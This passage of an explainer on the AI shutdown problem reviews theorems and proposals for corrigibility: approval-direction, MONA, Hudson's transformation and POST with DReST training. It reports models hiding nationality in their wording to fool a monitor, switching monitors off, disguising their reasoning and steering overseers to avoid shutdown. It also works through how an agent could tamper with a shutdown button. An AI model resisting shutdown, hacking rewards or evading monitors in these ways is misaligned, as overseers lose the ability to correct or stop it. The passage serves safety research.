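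6. If it prefers X to Y, it prefers a better chance of X and a smaller chance of Y.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what follows when it stays on, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what follows a shutdown. In outline, the proof is that an agent that does not mind tampering cares only about how the three actions change the chance of a press, so it takes the action that gives it the best chance of what it prefers.

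The third assumption most clearly describes a strongly goal-directed agent, because it rules out caring about the act of tampering itself. An assistant with a firm rule against touching the button would violate this assumption. The theorem also applies only to agents that care about what happens after the moment of shutdown. The first, fourth and fifth assumptions are forms of consistency. The second and sixth require little more than some foresight and good sense about risk, which any useful agent needs. The agent's goal can be broad or narrow. The agent doesn't need to search widely for a way to tamper, because the theorem assumes that option is already available, but it must reliably take the option it prefers.

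The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between staying on and shutting down, but Thornley's second theorem shows why a useful agent will often have such a preference. For example, an agent that discovers facts might have a short run or a long one, with between zero and five facts in each. It prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. If it finds a short run with four facts exactly as good as a long run with three, it must prefer a short run with five facts to that same long run. Each short run can therefore be exactly as good as at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run. This assumes that whenever the agent prefers neither of two prospects, it finds them equally good. Proposals for agents that do not care how long they run start by dropping that assumption.

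The first theorem assumes that the agent loses nothing by tampering. Thornley's third theorem covers cases where tampering requires a sacrifice, and shows that a more patient agent will give up more to avoid shutdown. Suppose the same agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and sees no benefit in running tomorrow if it discovers nothing. It will then give up all 50 of today's facts to avoid a shutdown tonight. But patience is also much of what makes an agent useful, because long projects require it to accept a smaller result now for a larger one later.

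Developers could try to break the third assumption by training an agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, and might still hide its behaviour, make threats, or build a decoy button. The aversion might also be too weak. In the clinic, an aversion worth 0.3 is enough to protect the button when a full book is worth 1, because disabling the button yields only 0.65. If a full book is worth 2, leaving the button alone yields 1.40 and disabling it yields 1.65. These are good reasons not to rely on such training alone, but they do not show that it would fail.

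### What a request changes

Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem leaves out the effect of requests, because it describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything. When Thorstad's dog picks something up on a walk, it would rather eat it than not, but once Thorstad asks the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it and does. In Thorstad's version, a person can first ask the agent to shut down, and the agent takes the request into account before deciding what to do about the shutdown button.

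The request can change what the agent believes. Suppose the manager tells the dental assistant that its messages may be giving patients dangerous advice about their medicines, and asks it to stop. The assistant now believes there is a 20% chance that continuing will seriously injure someone. If it counts such an injury as −10, and otherwise gets the book's full value of 1, disabling the button yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) − 0.05 = −1.25. That is less than the 0 it gets from shutting down, so it shuts down.

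The request may also change what the agent wants. An agent that respects people's preferences will see a difference between obeying a request and defying it, even if everything afterwards is the same. This violates Thornley's third assumption, so the theorem does not apply to that agent.

Neither effect helps with the assistant in the original calculation, which cares only about the appointment book. Even if it fully believes the manager's warning, the injury doesn't affect its score, the book still gets filled, and disabling the button still yields 0.95. The objection works only for an agent that already cares about what people want or what happens to them. The best-known argument that an agent should defer because it is uncertain about human preferences has the same limit. Hudson notes that it applies to an agent that is already trying to serve those preferences.

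Thorstad acknowledges that a defender of the theorem could assume an agent with no such concern, but replies that this assumption would need a defence, because not always doing what people want is very different from causing an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That is a fair reply to anyone who uses the theorem to predict catastrophe, which is Thorstad's target. It is less reassuring about everyday corrections, which seldom come with a warning. If the manager only wants to switch to a cheaper product, the request is little evidence that carrying on would hurt anybody, and even a fairly considerate assistant might conclude that the patients are better off with a full appointment book.

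Timing also matters. Thorstad's agent hears the request before it decides what to do about the button, but the assistant in the calculation acts earlier, when the probability of a shutdown is only 0.3. An agent that obeys requests to stop may still learn to avoid receiving them. To be safe at that earlier stage, it must already care about keeping the manager able to stop it.

The dog, presumably, drops things on request because someone taught it to. Much therefore depends on what training teaches an AI about shutdown.

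### Goals that fit the training data

In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, most reward functions make it worthwhile for an agent to keep its options open. Shutdown removes nearly all of those options. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that "most" here means most of the ways of redistributing the same rewards among the states the agent could be in. The result is therefore weak evidence about any particular AI, because developers do not choose rewards at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examined how much of the result still holds for trained agents.

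Many goals can fit the same training data. In the video game CoinRun, an agent must reach a coin. If the coin is at the end of every training level, an agent that aims for the coin behaves identically to one that aims for the end of the level, and both earn the same reward. The difference appears only when someone moves the coin. Agents trained this way have then ignored the coin and run to the end.

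Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or go on to other states, none of which it met in training. If a goal fits the training data and leads the agent to shut down here, swapping two of its rewards can give a goal that leads the agent to avoid shutdown. For example, the original goal might assign a reward of 5 to shutdown, which the agent can collect once, and 2 to each visit to a state that it can revisit indefinitely. Future rewards count for less than present ones. If all the visits together are worth as much as two visits now, staying on yields 4, so the agent shuts down. With the rewards swapped, shutdown yields 2 and staying on yields 10, so the agent avoids shutdown. The swapped goal fits the training data just as well as the original, because neither state appeared in the data.

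If there are n such states to revisit, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. The share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown is then at least n/(n + 1), which is half for one state and 90% for nine. To turn this share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals that fit.

The theorem also depends on other stated assumptions. The agent must learn a goal, which a system that only responds to its current instruction may not do. No reward can be negative, so staying on never lowers the agent's total reward. The agent must also look far enough ahead. If it discounts the future so steeply that all the later visits are worth less than one visit now, the swap no longer guarantees the result. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues more broadly that theorems of this kind give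 limited support to claims about a wide range of goals and situations, because they assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum of separate rewards and faces particular kinds of decision.

Thorstad disputes the assumption that all goals consistent with training are equally likely, arguing that models learn general concepts that carry over to new situations. A model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, most people have never come across somebody's pet albino snake with no one watching it, but they would walk away because they have learned what theft is. If training placed no constraint on new situations, an AI would be at least as likely to steal the snake as to leave it, and every further option, such as using it to scare children, would make leaving it even less likely.

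This is a strong objection, and nobody should treat n/(n + 1) as a forecast for a language model. But training can shape behaviour in new situations in ways the developers did not intend. When the coin moved, the CoinRun agents followed a general but wrong lesson from training rather than choosing at random. Arghal and colleagues' maze agent, which went after a useless key, may have done the same. An assistant rewarded in training for finishing jobs despite obstacles could likewise treat a shutdown as another obstacle.

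Thorstad's snake example assumes a person who has learned sound moral judgement from experience, and an AI would need to have learned similarly sound judgement about shutdown. Thorstad accepts that current training may include little experience of shutdown requests, and agrees that adding plenty of it would make models safer. Neither the theorem nor the snake example can show whether a given model has learned this judgement, so it has to be tested by experiment.

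### How far the theorems reach

The theorems show that an agent will try to prevent a shutdown if it prefers the outcome of staying on, can affect whether it is shut down without giving up too much, and gives no weight to the shutdown request or to the tampering itself. They do not show that training produces such agents. Thornley starts with an agent that already has its preferences, and Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a randomly selected goal.

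The dental assistant example shows that narrowing an agent's goals would not solve the problem, and shortening its time horizon makes it less useful. An agent that cared about how it acts as well as the results could leave its shutdown button alone even when tampering with it would bring about the results it wants. Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might mean giving up utility maximisation, though they did not know what could replace it.

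## Judging actions instead of outcomes

An agent that ranks its options by their outcomes has a reason to resist shutdown whenever it expects better outcomes from staying on. Some researchers propose instead that an agent choose whichever action is rated highest at the time. The rating can still reflect the future, because judging an action well includes considering its consequences. But once the agent has the rating, it gains nothing by making sure the predicted consequences occur.

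### Acting on approval

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, developed the best-known design for judging actions instead of outcomes in the 2010s. *Abstract approval-direction* describes a system that chooses the action its human operator would, upon reflection, consider best. An approval-directed dental assistant would estimate how the practice manager would rate each action available to it. She would rate offering a cancelled slot to the waiting list highly and disabling the shutdown button very poorly. The assistant would therefore leave the button alone even if disabling it would fill the appointment book. Thornley's first theorem does not cover this assistant, because it counts tampering itself as bad, apart from any effect on outcomes.

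In "Corrigibility", a post with the same title as the paper by Soares and colleagues, Christiano claims that a benign agent of this kind will be robustly corrigible. He uses the word broadly to include keeping people informed and in effective control.

An agent that wants high ratings might try to get them by manipulating the person who gives them. *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, a recent reassessment of Christiano's idea, explains that an agent can avoid this by going by the person's current judgement of an action instead of seeking their future approval. For example, an assistant could flatter its manager until she approves of everything it does. This would be a good plan if the assistant wanted her future approval, but a bad one by her current judgement, because she does not want to be flattered into agreement. The post compares this to someone who takes pride in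 being honest because a person they admire values honesty. They would not trick that person into thinking them honest, even if they were sure to get away with it.

The post leaves two problems open. First, an AI may need billions or trillions of judgements about its plans, far more than people could supply. It therefore has to consult a learned model of its supervisor, which may differ from the real person. Second, the supervisor's knowledge limits the AI. An AI inventing new nanotechnology would consider ideas its supervisor doesn't understand. Rejecting everything unfamiliar would take away much of the AI's ability, but approval no longer offers protection if the supervisor accepts ideas without understanding them.

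Even so, mistakes in rating actions should usually do less damage than mistakes in specifying an outcome. The manager gets a mediocre assistant if she rates actions carelessly, but a carelessly specified outcome may give the assistant a reason to stop her from fixing the mistake.

### Forecasts in place of later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned approval into a training method. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and training strengthens an action according to its own reward plus the rewards that follow:

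r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops every term after the first and adds an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be:

r₁ + approval₁

Judging actions instead of outcomes makes the agent myopic, meaning that it optimizes only the reward for its present action. The overseer therefore has to consider the long-term consequences when judging each action.

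MONA targets reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designers would not want. Suppose the dental assistant changes the booking software on Monday so that provisional bookings count as full ones, then enters dozens of provisional bookings on Tuesday. In ordinary training, Tuesday's reward reinforces Monday's change. With MONA, the reward for the change depends only on the manager's assessment of it on Monday. A change that looks pointless to her earns no reward, so she doesn't have to detect the trick.

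Disabling a shutdown button has the same structure, since its benefit comes in later steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. The agent could still gain by persuading the manager that disabling the button is routine maintenance. MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step, so each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge and too small to do unacceptable damage.

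The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, wrote test cases for a programming task and then code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. With MONA, it received less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

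In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It wrote that a Welsh applicant had a very low debt-to-income ratio, and that an otherwise identical English applicant had very little disposable income. The monitor rarely penalised this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and swapping the nationality had little effect on its results.

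In the third setting, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera and get reward for both boxes, while the myopic agent pushed in one box as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this contrast. It also stresses that MONA needs both of its parts, because a myopic agent will still take a hack that is rewarded immediately, and an agent that optimises over many steps can use them to influence its overseer's approval.

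The approval must also remain a forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model decide each loan and rated the summary by the result, the agent went back to hiding nationality in the summary's tone. A prediction market could fail the same way, because traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and push up the approval without the overseer learning why.

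This restriction can keep an AI from learning good actions that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move hard or impossible to learn, and in January 2025 they advised against using the method on the systems of the time. A dental clinic would lose little, because the manager understands nearly every useful step. The loss grows as an AI becomes more capable than its overseer, which is also when people would most want the protection.

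### A goal that accepts updates

Hudson's corrigibility transformation, published in October 2025 and revised in August 2026, avoids this loss by letting the AI make the forecast itself. It takes almost any goal and produces a version that gives the agent no reason to avoid correction. It has four steps:

1. Let the agent refuse updates at no cost. With each action, it also chooses whether to accept or refuse any shutdown or change of goal that arrives. The shutdown button becomes a request.
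2. For each action, predict how well the original goal would do in the long run if the agent took that action and refused updates.
3. Pay the agent that amount at once, after it has chosen the action but before it carries it out. Pay the same amount whether it accepts or refuses, and give no weight to later payments.
4. Add a small bonus if the agent chooses to accept.

With the clinic's earlier figures (a 0.3 chance of a press, and a cost of 0.05 for disabling or pressing the button) and a bonus of 0.01, the scores are:

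| Action | Updates | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | Refuse | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Leave the button alone | Accept | 0.70 | 1.01 |
| Disable it | Refuse | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Disable it | Accept | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Press it | Refuse | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Press it | Accept | −0.05 | 0.96 |

The assistant can ignore a press without penalty, so disabling the button would waste effort even under the original goal. That leaves refusing a press as the only resistance worth considering, and the bonus makes accepting the better choice, as the manager wants.

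Unlike the earlier payment for shutdown, which needed careful tuning, the bonus can be any positive amount, because the assistant can earn it with every action. If a second dentist arrives and a full book becomes worth 3, leaving the button alone still scores higher, at 3.01 against 2.96. The assistant also has no reason to provoke a shutdown, since it earns the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not the manager asks.

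The transformation also avoids the coin-toss problem that utility indifference had, because an agent that refuses updates expects 5 whether or not it builds an arm to press its button on tails. The prediction concerns something the agent can do, so it can be checked during training against what happens when the agent refuses.

Hudson's formal test for a corrigible goal is whether the agent's best actions would stay the same if updates through the designated channels had no effect. The transformed goal passes as long as the original goal assigns no intrinsic value to its own survival. Hudson also proves that, until an update arrives, the agent serves the original goal as well as an agent that pursues it directly, provided the world does not react to which of the two goals the agent has. It may do better because it uses no resources to resist updates. When updates have no effect, no other corrigible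 goal serves the original goal better.

Under the basic version, the assistant still has a reason to make the second program, which phones patients, disobedient. Hudson's extension lets the assistant refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, and penalises it for creating incorrigible agents by more than it could gain from them. This requires a list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson concedes that nobody has a comprehensive definition of creating an agent, and suggests that, for now, developers could count training a neural network on an incorrigible goal as one such action.

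### Interruption partway through an action

Yue needed her agent to stop in the middle of a job. An agent might accept every update and still finish what it is doing first, so Hudson defines a stricter property. A goal is interruptible if it gives the agent no reason to resist updates or to avoid an override partway through an action. Transformed goals are interruptible. Hudson then proves that, if the agent has a rich enough set of actions, no consequentialist goal (one that ranks actions by the states of the world they lead to) can be interruptible.

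Suppose the dental assistant phones twenty patients as a single action. The manager has a 0.30 chance of interrupting the calls partway if the assistant uses the shared line, and a 0.25 chance if it uses a private line. A finished round of calls is worth 1 and an interrupted one 0.4, so the shared line has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82 and the private line 0.85. The assistant picks the private line, although it would have no preference if the manager never interrupted.

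The designers could raise the value of an interrupted round to 1. But if another list of patients would make a finished round worth 2, and an interruption leaves the clinic in the same state with either list, that state would have to be worth both 1 and 2. The transformed goal avoids this problem because it scores each call plan before the calling starts, as if no interruption could succeed.

Hudson's condition makes "rich enough" exact. For every action a, there must be another action a′ such that

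D(a, a′) < p(a′)

Here p(a′) is the chance that a′ ends in an interruption. D(a, a′) adds up how much the two actions differ in the probability of each uninterrupted outcome. The phone lines satisfy the condition, because they differ by 0.05 and each has at least a 0.25 chance of interruption. An action that rules out interruption cannot satisfy it, because D is then at least as large as p(a′). The theorem therefore applies only where every action leaves people some chance to step in. It would cover a clinic where the manager can usually find the plug, but not the calculation in which the assistant always succeeds in disabling the button.

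Of these results, this theorem comes closest to directly answering whether corrigibility needs weak goals. Where the condition holds, an agent whose goal ranks actions by their outcomes cannot be fully indifferent to interruption. But the theorem restricts only one of the five parts of goal-directedness. An agent with a transformed goal has to be non-consequentialist about what it is rewarded for, but it can still forecast as far ahead as anyone likes, care about the whole town, behave consistently and search hard for the best plan. If training can produce such an agent, long projects do not require the kind of goal that pessimists worry about.

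Consequentialist goals can still be corrigible in the weaker sense if updates take effect only when an action ends. Whether that is enough depends on how long an action lasts. Yue could have waited for her agent to delete one email, but not for it to finish clearing the inbox.

### Grid worlds and a monitored coding task

Hudson tested the transformation in two grid worlds against four alternatives: ordinary training, a small reward for accepting updates, a large reward for accepting them, and an agent that could not refuse updates. In the first world, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach its goal, and each tile shut it down 90% of the time. Only one tile was a designated channel, and the agent could disable each tile by pressing a separate button. Hudson wanted the agent to accept shutdown from the designated tile and disable only the other one.

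With the transformation, agents accepted shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, and in 92% when the undesignated tile was already off. That is about as often as the designated tile sent a signal. No alternative reached 10%. When the designated tile was off, every transformed agent reached the goal.

The agents that could not refuse disabled the designated tile in 62.5% of runs, and in 79.7% when that tile was the only one active. As the theory predicts, taking away an agent's ability to disobey gave it a reason to prevent the order.

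In the second world, the agent earned reward for picking both ripe and unripe fruit. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. Agents with ordinary training refused the update about 95% of the time, while transformed agents accepted it 95% to 98% of the time. Agents that could not refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit, and also picked fewer ripe fruit. A large reward for accepting the update worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% when fruit was scarce. Those agents also often left a ripe fruit beside them to look for a supervised one, which is a mild form of seeking correction for its own sake.

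A later version of the paper, which Hudson presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds an experiment with language models. Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo each received 64 programming problems whose tests no honest solution could pass. The prompt included an instruction to cheat and a warning that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could switch the monitor off with a simple command, they did so in 73.4% of cases on average. When the prompt contained a transformed version of the goal, they did so in 1.0% of cases. They still cheated on the tests 92.2% of the time, close to the 91.7% rate when they could not disable the monitor.

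The fall in disabling is less impressive than it looks because the transformed prompt explicitly forbade disabling the monitor. The original prompt told the models to pass the tests without getting caught, while the transformed one told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". A plain ban on disabling it might have worked as well.

When Kimi-K2.5 had no option to disable the monitor, it tried to disguise its reasoning in 42.3% of the cases where it cheated under the original goal, and in 0.2% under the transformed goal. That fits the theory, since an agent that plans as if the monitor were about to go off has no reason to disguise its reasoning. But the new prompt also dropped the aim of not getting caught, which may explain part of the change. Hudson expects training on transformed rewards to instil the behaviour more robustly than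 a prompt, but has not tested this on language models.

### Where the transformation can fail

The models' continued cheating follows from the design, because an AI with a transformed goal still does whatever serves its original goal until someone corrects it. Hudson's blog post *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* describes an AI that wants only to make paperclips and is partway through taking over the world. If it were corrigible, it would stop without complaint when someone said "please stop", but that helps only if someone notices the takeover in time. A dental assistant with a transformed goal would likewise double-book the hygienist until the manager objected.

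MONA offers some protection that Hudson's method lacks. In Hudson's method, the AI learns to make forecasts from the results of its actions. MONA excludes this feedback because it makes long reward hacks worthwhile again. With a transformed goal, the loan model would accept a correction but would have the same incentive as before to hide nationality in its summaries. Hudson notes that a person could supply the forecasts instead, which would restore MONA's protection but also make the AI less capable, as MONA does.

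The theory also requires someone to designate the update channels in advance. The agent has no reason to avoid updates through those channels, but it still has a reason to avoid updates through any others, and in the first grid world Hudson wanted it to avoid them. This protects the assistant from a patient who tries to switch it off, but it is dangerous for a manager whose button has broken and who tries to pull the plug instead. If the designers of Yue's agent had designated only typed messages, a more strongly goal-directed version might have had a reason to stop her from killing its processes. Hudson recommends a network of many signals, including one that shuts the agent down when another channel fails.

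Even a designated channel is safe only if disrupting it lowers the agent's score. If disabling the button didn't lower the score, the assistant would score 1.01 whether or not it disabled the button. If the button shared a phone line that the assistant could cancel to save the clinic money, and the saving added 0.02 to the score, cancelling the line would score 1.03. The assistant would then remove the manager's control without aiming to avoid shutdown. The transformation also gives the assistant no reason to repair a broken button or keep the manager informed, unless the original goal already does. The transformation therefore falls well short of the four conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent.

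All of this assumes that training produces an agent that cares only about its immediate reward. Hudson argues that myopia may be the default, because a system needs some training signal to acquire long-term goals. This is more plausible for a network trained from scratch than for a language model that has already learned from many human plans. Farquhar and colleagues similarly acknowledge that although their method removes an incentive for multi-step reward hacks, a model may still pursue them if its developers have given it a character that inclines it to do so.

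Hudson's theory also assumes that the agent weighs only what its present choice causes. An agent could instead treat its choice as settling what it does at every similar moment. It might then act at each step to benefit itself at the next, expecting that it had done the same at the step before. A commenter on Hudson's post argues that reinforcement learning may favour the second kind of reasoning, because training adjusts the agent's whole policy. Hudson thinks reinforcement learning will favour the first kind, but acknowledges that nobody has a robust way to select for it.

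If training failed and left the assistant with its original goal, letting it refuse without penalty would make things worse for the manager. The assistant would get its highest score, 1.00, by leaving the button alone and ignoring her when she pressed it. Hudson cannot leave refusal out of training, because the agent has to refuse some updates for its forecasts to be accurate, but Hudson expects that developers could make such refusals steadily rarer.

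An approval-trained agent that turned out to be far-sighted would go wrong in a different way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, points out that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to something else. A manager who approves of filling a cancelled appointment slot is approving of a means. An assistant that sought the most total approval from her over the year would have a reason to cancel appointments so that it could fill the slots again.

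## Agents that do not care how long they run

The dental assistant protects itself because it prefers a long run with a full appointment book to a short run with an emptier one. Developers could try to train away that preference and leave the rest of the goal unchanged. Thornley (2025) argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that such an agent would let people shut it down and could still plan ahead and work hard while it ran.

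### Gaps between preferences

Thornley explains the idea with ice cream. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, but like mint with chocolate chips better than plain mint and always choose it. Yet they may still have no preference between pistachio and mint with chips.

This person prefers mint with chips to plain mint but has no preference between pistachio and either mint. They are not indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, because if they liked the two exactly equally, adding chips would make them prefer the mint. Decision theorists call preferences with such gaps incomplete. No single scale can represent them, because pistachio would need the same score as both mints, and mint with chips must score higher than plain mint.

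Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. The proposal is to train agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is one possible run of the agent from start to shutdown:

1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length.
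2. It has no preference between any two runs of different lengths.

Under POST, if two runs both end on Friday, the dental assistant prefers the one with the fuller appointment book. It has no preference between a run that ends on Friday and one that lasts until Christmas, however full the book is in either. This lack of preference is stronger than in the ice-cream case, where adding raisins to the mint would make Thornley choose pistachio. Thornley had earlier proved that a useful agent will often care when it shuts down, but that theorem does not apply here because it assumes that an agent without a preference finds its options equally good.

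### Why the agent would not pay to stay on

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between short and long runs need not choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it, because a competent agent never faces a choice between two certain run lengths. Whatever the agent does, its run might end soon or might continue. Its options are therefore gambles over the same set of run lengths, and it can have preferences between those gambles.

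Thornley adds a condition that links an agent's preferences to what it would give up for influence. If an ice-cream shop spins a wheel to choose the flavour of your free cone, and you have no preference among the flavours, you would not pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference among run lengths should not give anything up to make one of them more likely.

Suppose the manager will probably shut the assistant down tonight. The assistant could disable the button, but doing so would take the time it needs to fill one appointment. The table gives the total number of appointments it would fill in each case, with the probability of that case in brackets.

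| Action | Run ends tonight | Run ends tomorrow night | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 (90%) | 30 (10%) | 12 |
| Disable it | 9 (10%) | 29 (90%) | 27 |

An assistant that maximises the expected total disables the button. A POST assistant compares the actions separately for each run length. Leaving the button alone gives it 10 appointments instead of 9 if the run ends tonight, and 30 instead of 29 if the run ends tomorrow, so it leaves the button alone. Disabling the button would make the longer run more likely, but the assistant does not value that.

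This comparison does not settle cases where one action is better for short runs and another for long ones. With further assumptions about the consistency of the agent's preferences, Thornley proves that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different run lengths. It chooses X over Y whenever

Σ uₗ(X) > Σ uₗ(Y)

Here uₗ(X) is the expected utility of X if the run has length l, and the sum covers every possible length. In the table, leaving the button alone scores 10 + 30 = 40 and disabling it scores 38. Suppose the assistant could instead spend the morning correcting patients' phone numbers, which would leave it with 8 appointments by tonight or 35 by tomorrow night. This option scores 8 + 35 = 43, so the assistant chooses it. A POST agent can therefore invest in the future. Its designers can also give some run lengths more weight than others, as though those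 lengths were more likely.

Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any given moment. Such a person might save for a pension but would not pay for a life-saving operation. The agent needs no false belief to act this way, and it can know that disabling the button would prevent shutdown.

If the argument holds, an agent can accept shutdown and still be strongly goal-directed in most respects. It can judge actions by their outcomes, look years ahead, care about the whole town and search hard for the best plan. But POST covers only shutdown. If the manager rewrites the assistant's goal while it is running, the length of the run need not change, so the assistant may still prefer to keep its old goal. She would be safer shutting the assistant down before changing its goal.

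### When resistance is free

The argument works only if resisting shutdown hinders the agent's goal at least slightly. Thornley expects that it nearly always will, because resistance uses time and computing power that could have gone towards the goal. One exception is an agent that makes paperclips and builds its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Nobody can then reach the button, even though the agent wasn't trying to protect itself. Thornley recommends several independent ways to shut an agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

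Agents that create other agents raise a harder problem. In a comment under *Towards shutdownable agents*, a June 2026 post about experiments with POST, Thornley concedes that POST alone does not guarantee that an agent will avoid creating helpers that resist shutdown. The agent will create them if doing so looks good enough at every run length. Thornley hopes that most helpers will be exact copies, which would inherit POST, and that people will notice if an agent tries to train a different kind.

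An agent may also arrange in advance to resist shutdown only when it has good news. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to be quiet or busy. On a quiet day, the assistant will certainly keep running but fill no appointments. On a busy day, it could fill three, but there is an 80% chance that the manager shuts it down the night before. One in six runs that last through tomorrow therefore includes a busy day, so these runs add an average of 0.5 appointments. If the assistant first builds a program that cuts the chance of shutdown before a busy day to 20%, four in nine of these runs include a busy day, and the average rises to 1.33. The program raises the average for runs that last through tomorrow without lowering it for shorter runs.

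If both run lengths count equally, the assistant would build the program when doing so meant giving up less than about 0.4 appointments in each. Thornley, who works through a similar case, replies that such preparations will usually lose the agent more than they gain. An agent that does make them will choose the method that sacrifices least, which will probably be easy to spot because hiding it takes extra effort. That is reassuring only if somebody is watching and can intervene before the program is ready.

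### Teaching an agent to vary its run length

Ordinary training tends to produce an agent that always picks whichever run earns more reward. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward for teaching POST instead, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent faces the same situation many times and earns less reward for choosing a run length that it has already chosen often. It cannot observe or remember its earlier choices, so it cannot alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at random each time and then do as well as it can within that length.

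In their experiments, an agent collects coins in a small maze. It can press a button that delays shutdown, which may let it reach more valuable coins. On the i-th attempt, a coin of value c earns

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here *λ* is a number between 0 and 1, *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen this run length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the greatest total coin value the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by *m* stops the agent from earning more reward on long runs just because they offer more coins.

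Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the longer of two lengths ten times in a row. Choosing the longer length again multiplies its reward by 0.9⁵ (about 0.59), while choosing the shorter one multiplies it by 0.9⁻⁵ (about 1.69).

The researchers use two measures to check what the agent has learned. Neutrality measures how evenly it spreads its choices over the available run lengths, using Shannon entropy:

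Neutrality = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)

where p(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the longer run 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0.

Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length:

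Usefulness = Σ p(l) × E[C | l] / max E[C | l]

C is the total value of the coins, and the maximum is over everything an agent could do in a run of length l. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes expected reward under DReST also maximizes both measures.

### Results in mazes and language models

The first experiments used very simple agents, each trained in a single maze. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 mazes with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 mazes with new designs. Their averages over five training runs were:

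| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, PPO | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary reward, A2C | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| DReST, PPO | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| DReST, A2C | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents' higher Usefulness surprised the researchers. Agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training mazes but worse on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices kept the DReST agents from learning the training mazes too closely. Usefulness compares each run only with others of the same length, so these scores do not show that the DReST agents collected more coins overall.

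Cullen and colleagues also used DReST to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the mazes. In 1,000 test questions, it chose the best short run 564 times and the best long run 436 times, and never chose a worse option. A model with ordinary training always chose the long run. When the models could influence a human overseer to get a longer run, the ordinary model did so 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. The drop is large, but a model that had only learned to answer such questions at random would also score close to 47%.

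*Towards shutdownable agents* (the June post) addresses this doubt with experiments on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a wider range of tasks. After DReST training, both models scored almost 1 on Neutrality and Usefulness. The researchers then gave them 500 questions of a kind not used in training. As in the dental assistant's choice about its button, a model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at each run length, and doing so raised the expected score.

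| Model | Average probability of paying, before → after | Questions where paying was the likeliest answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53% → 0% |

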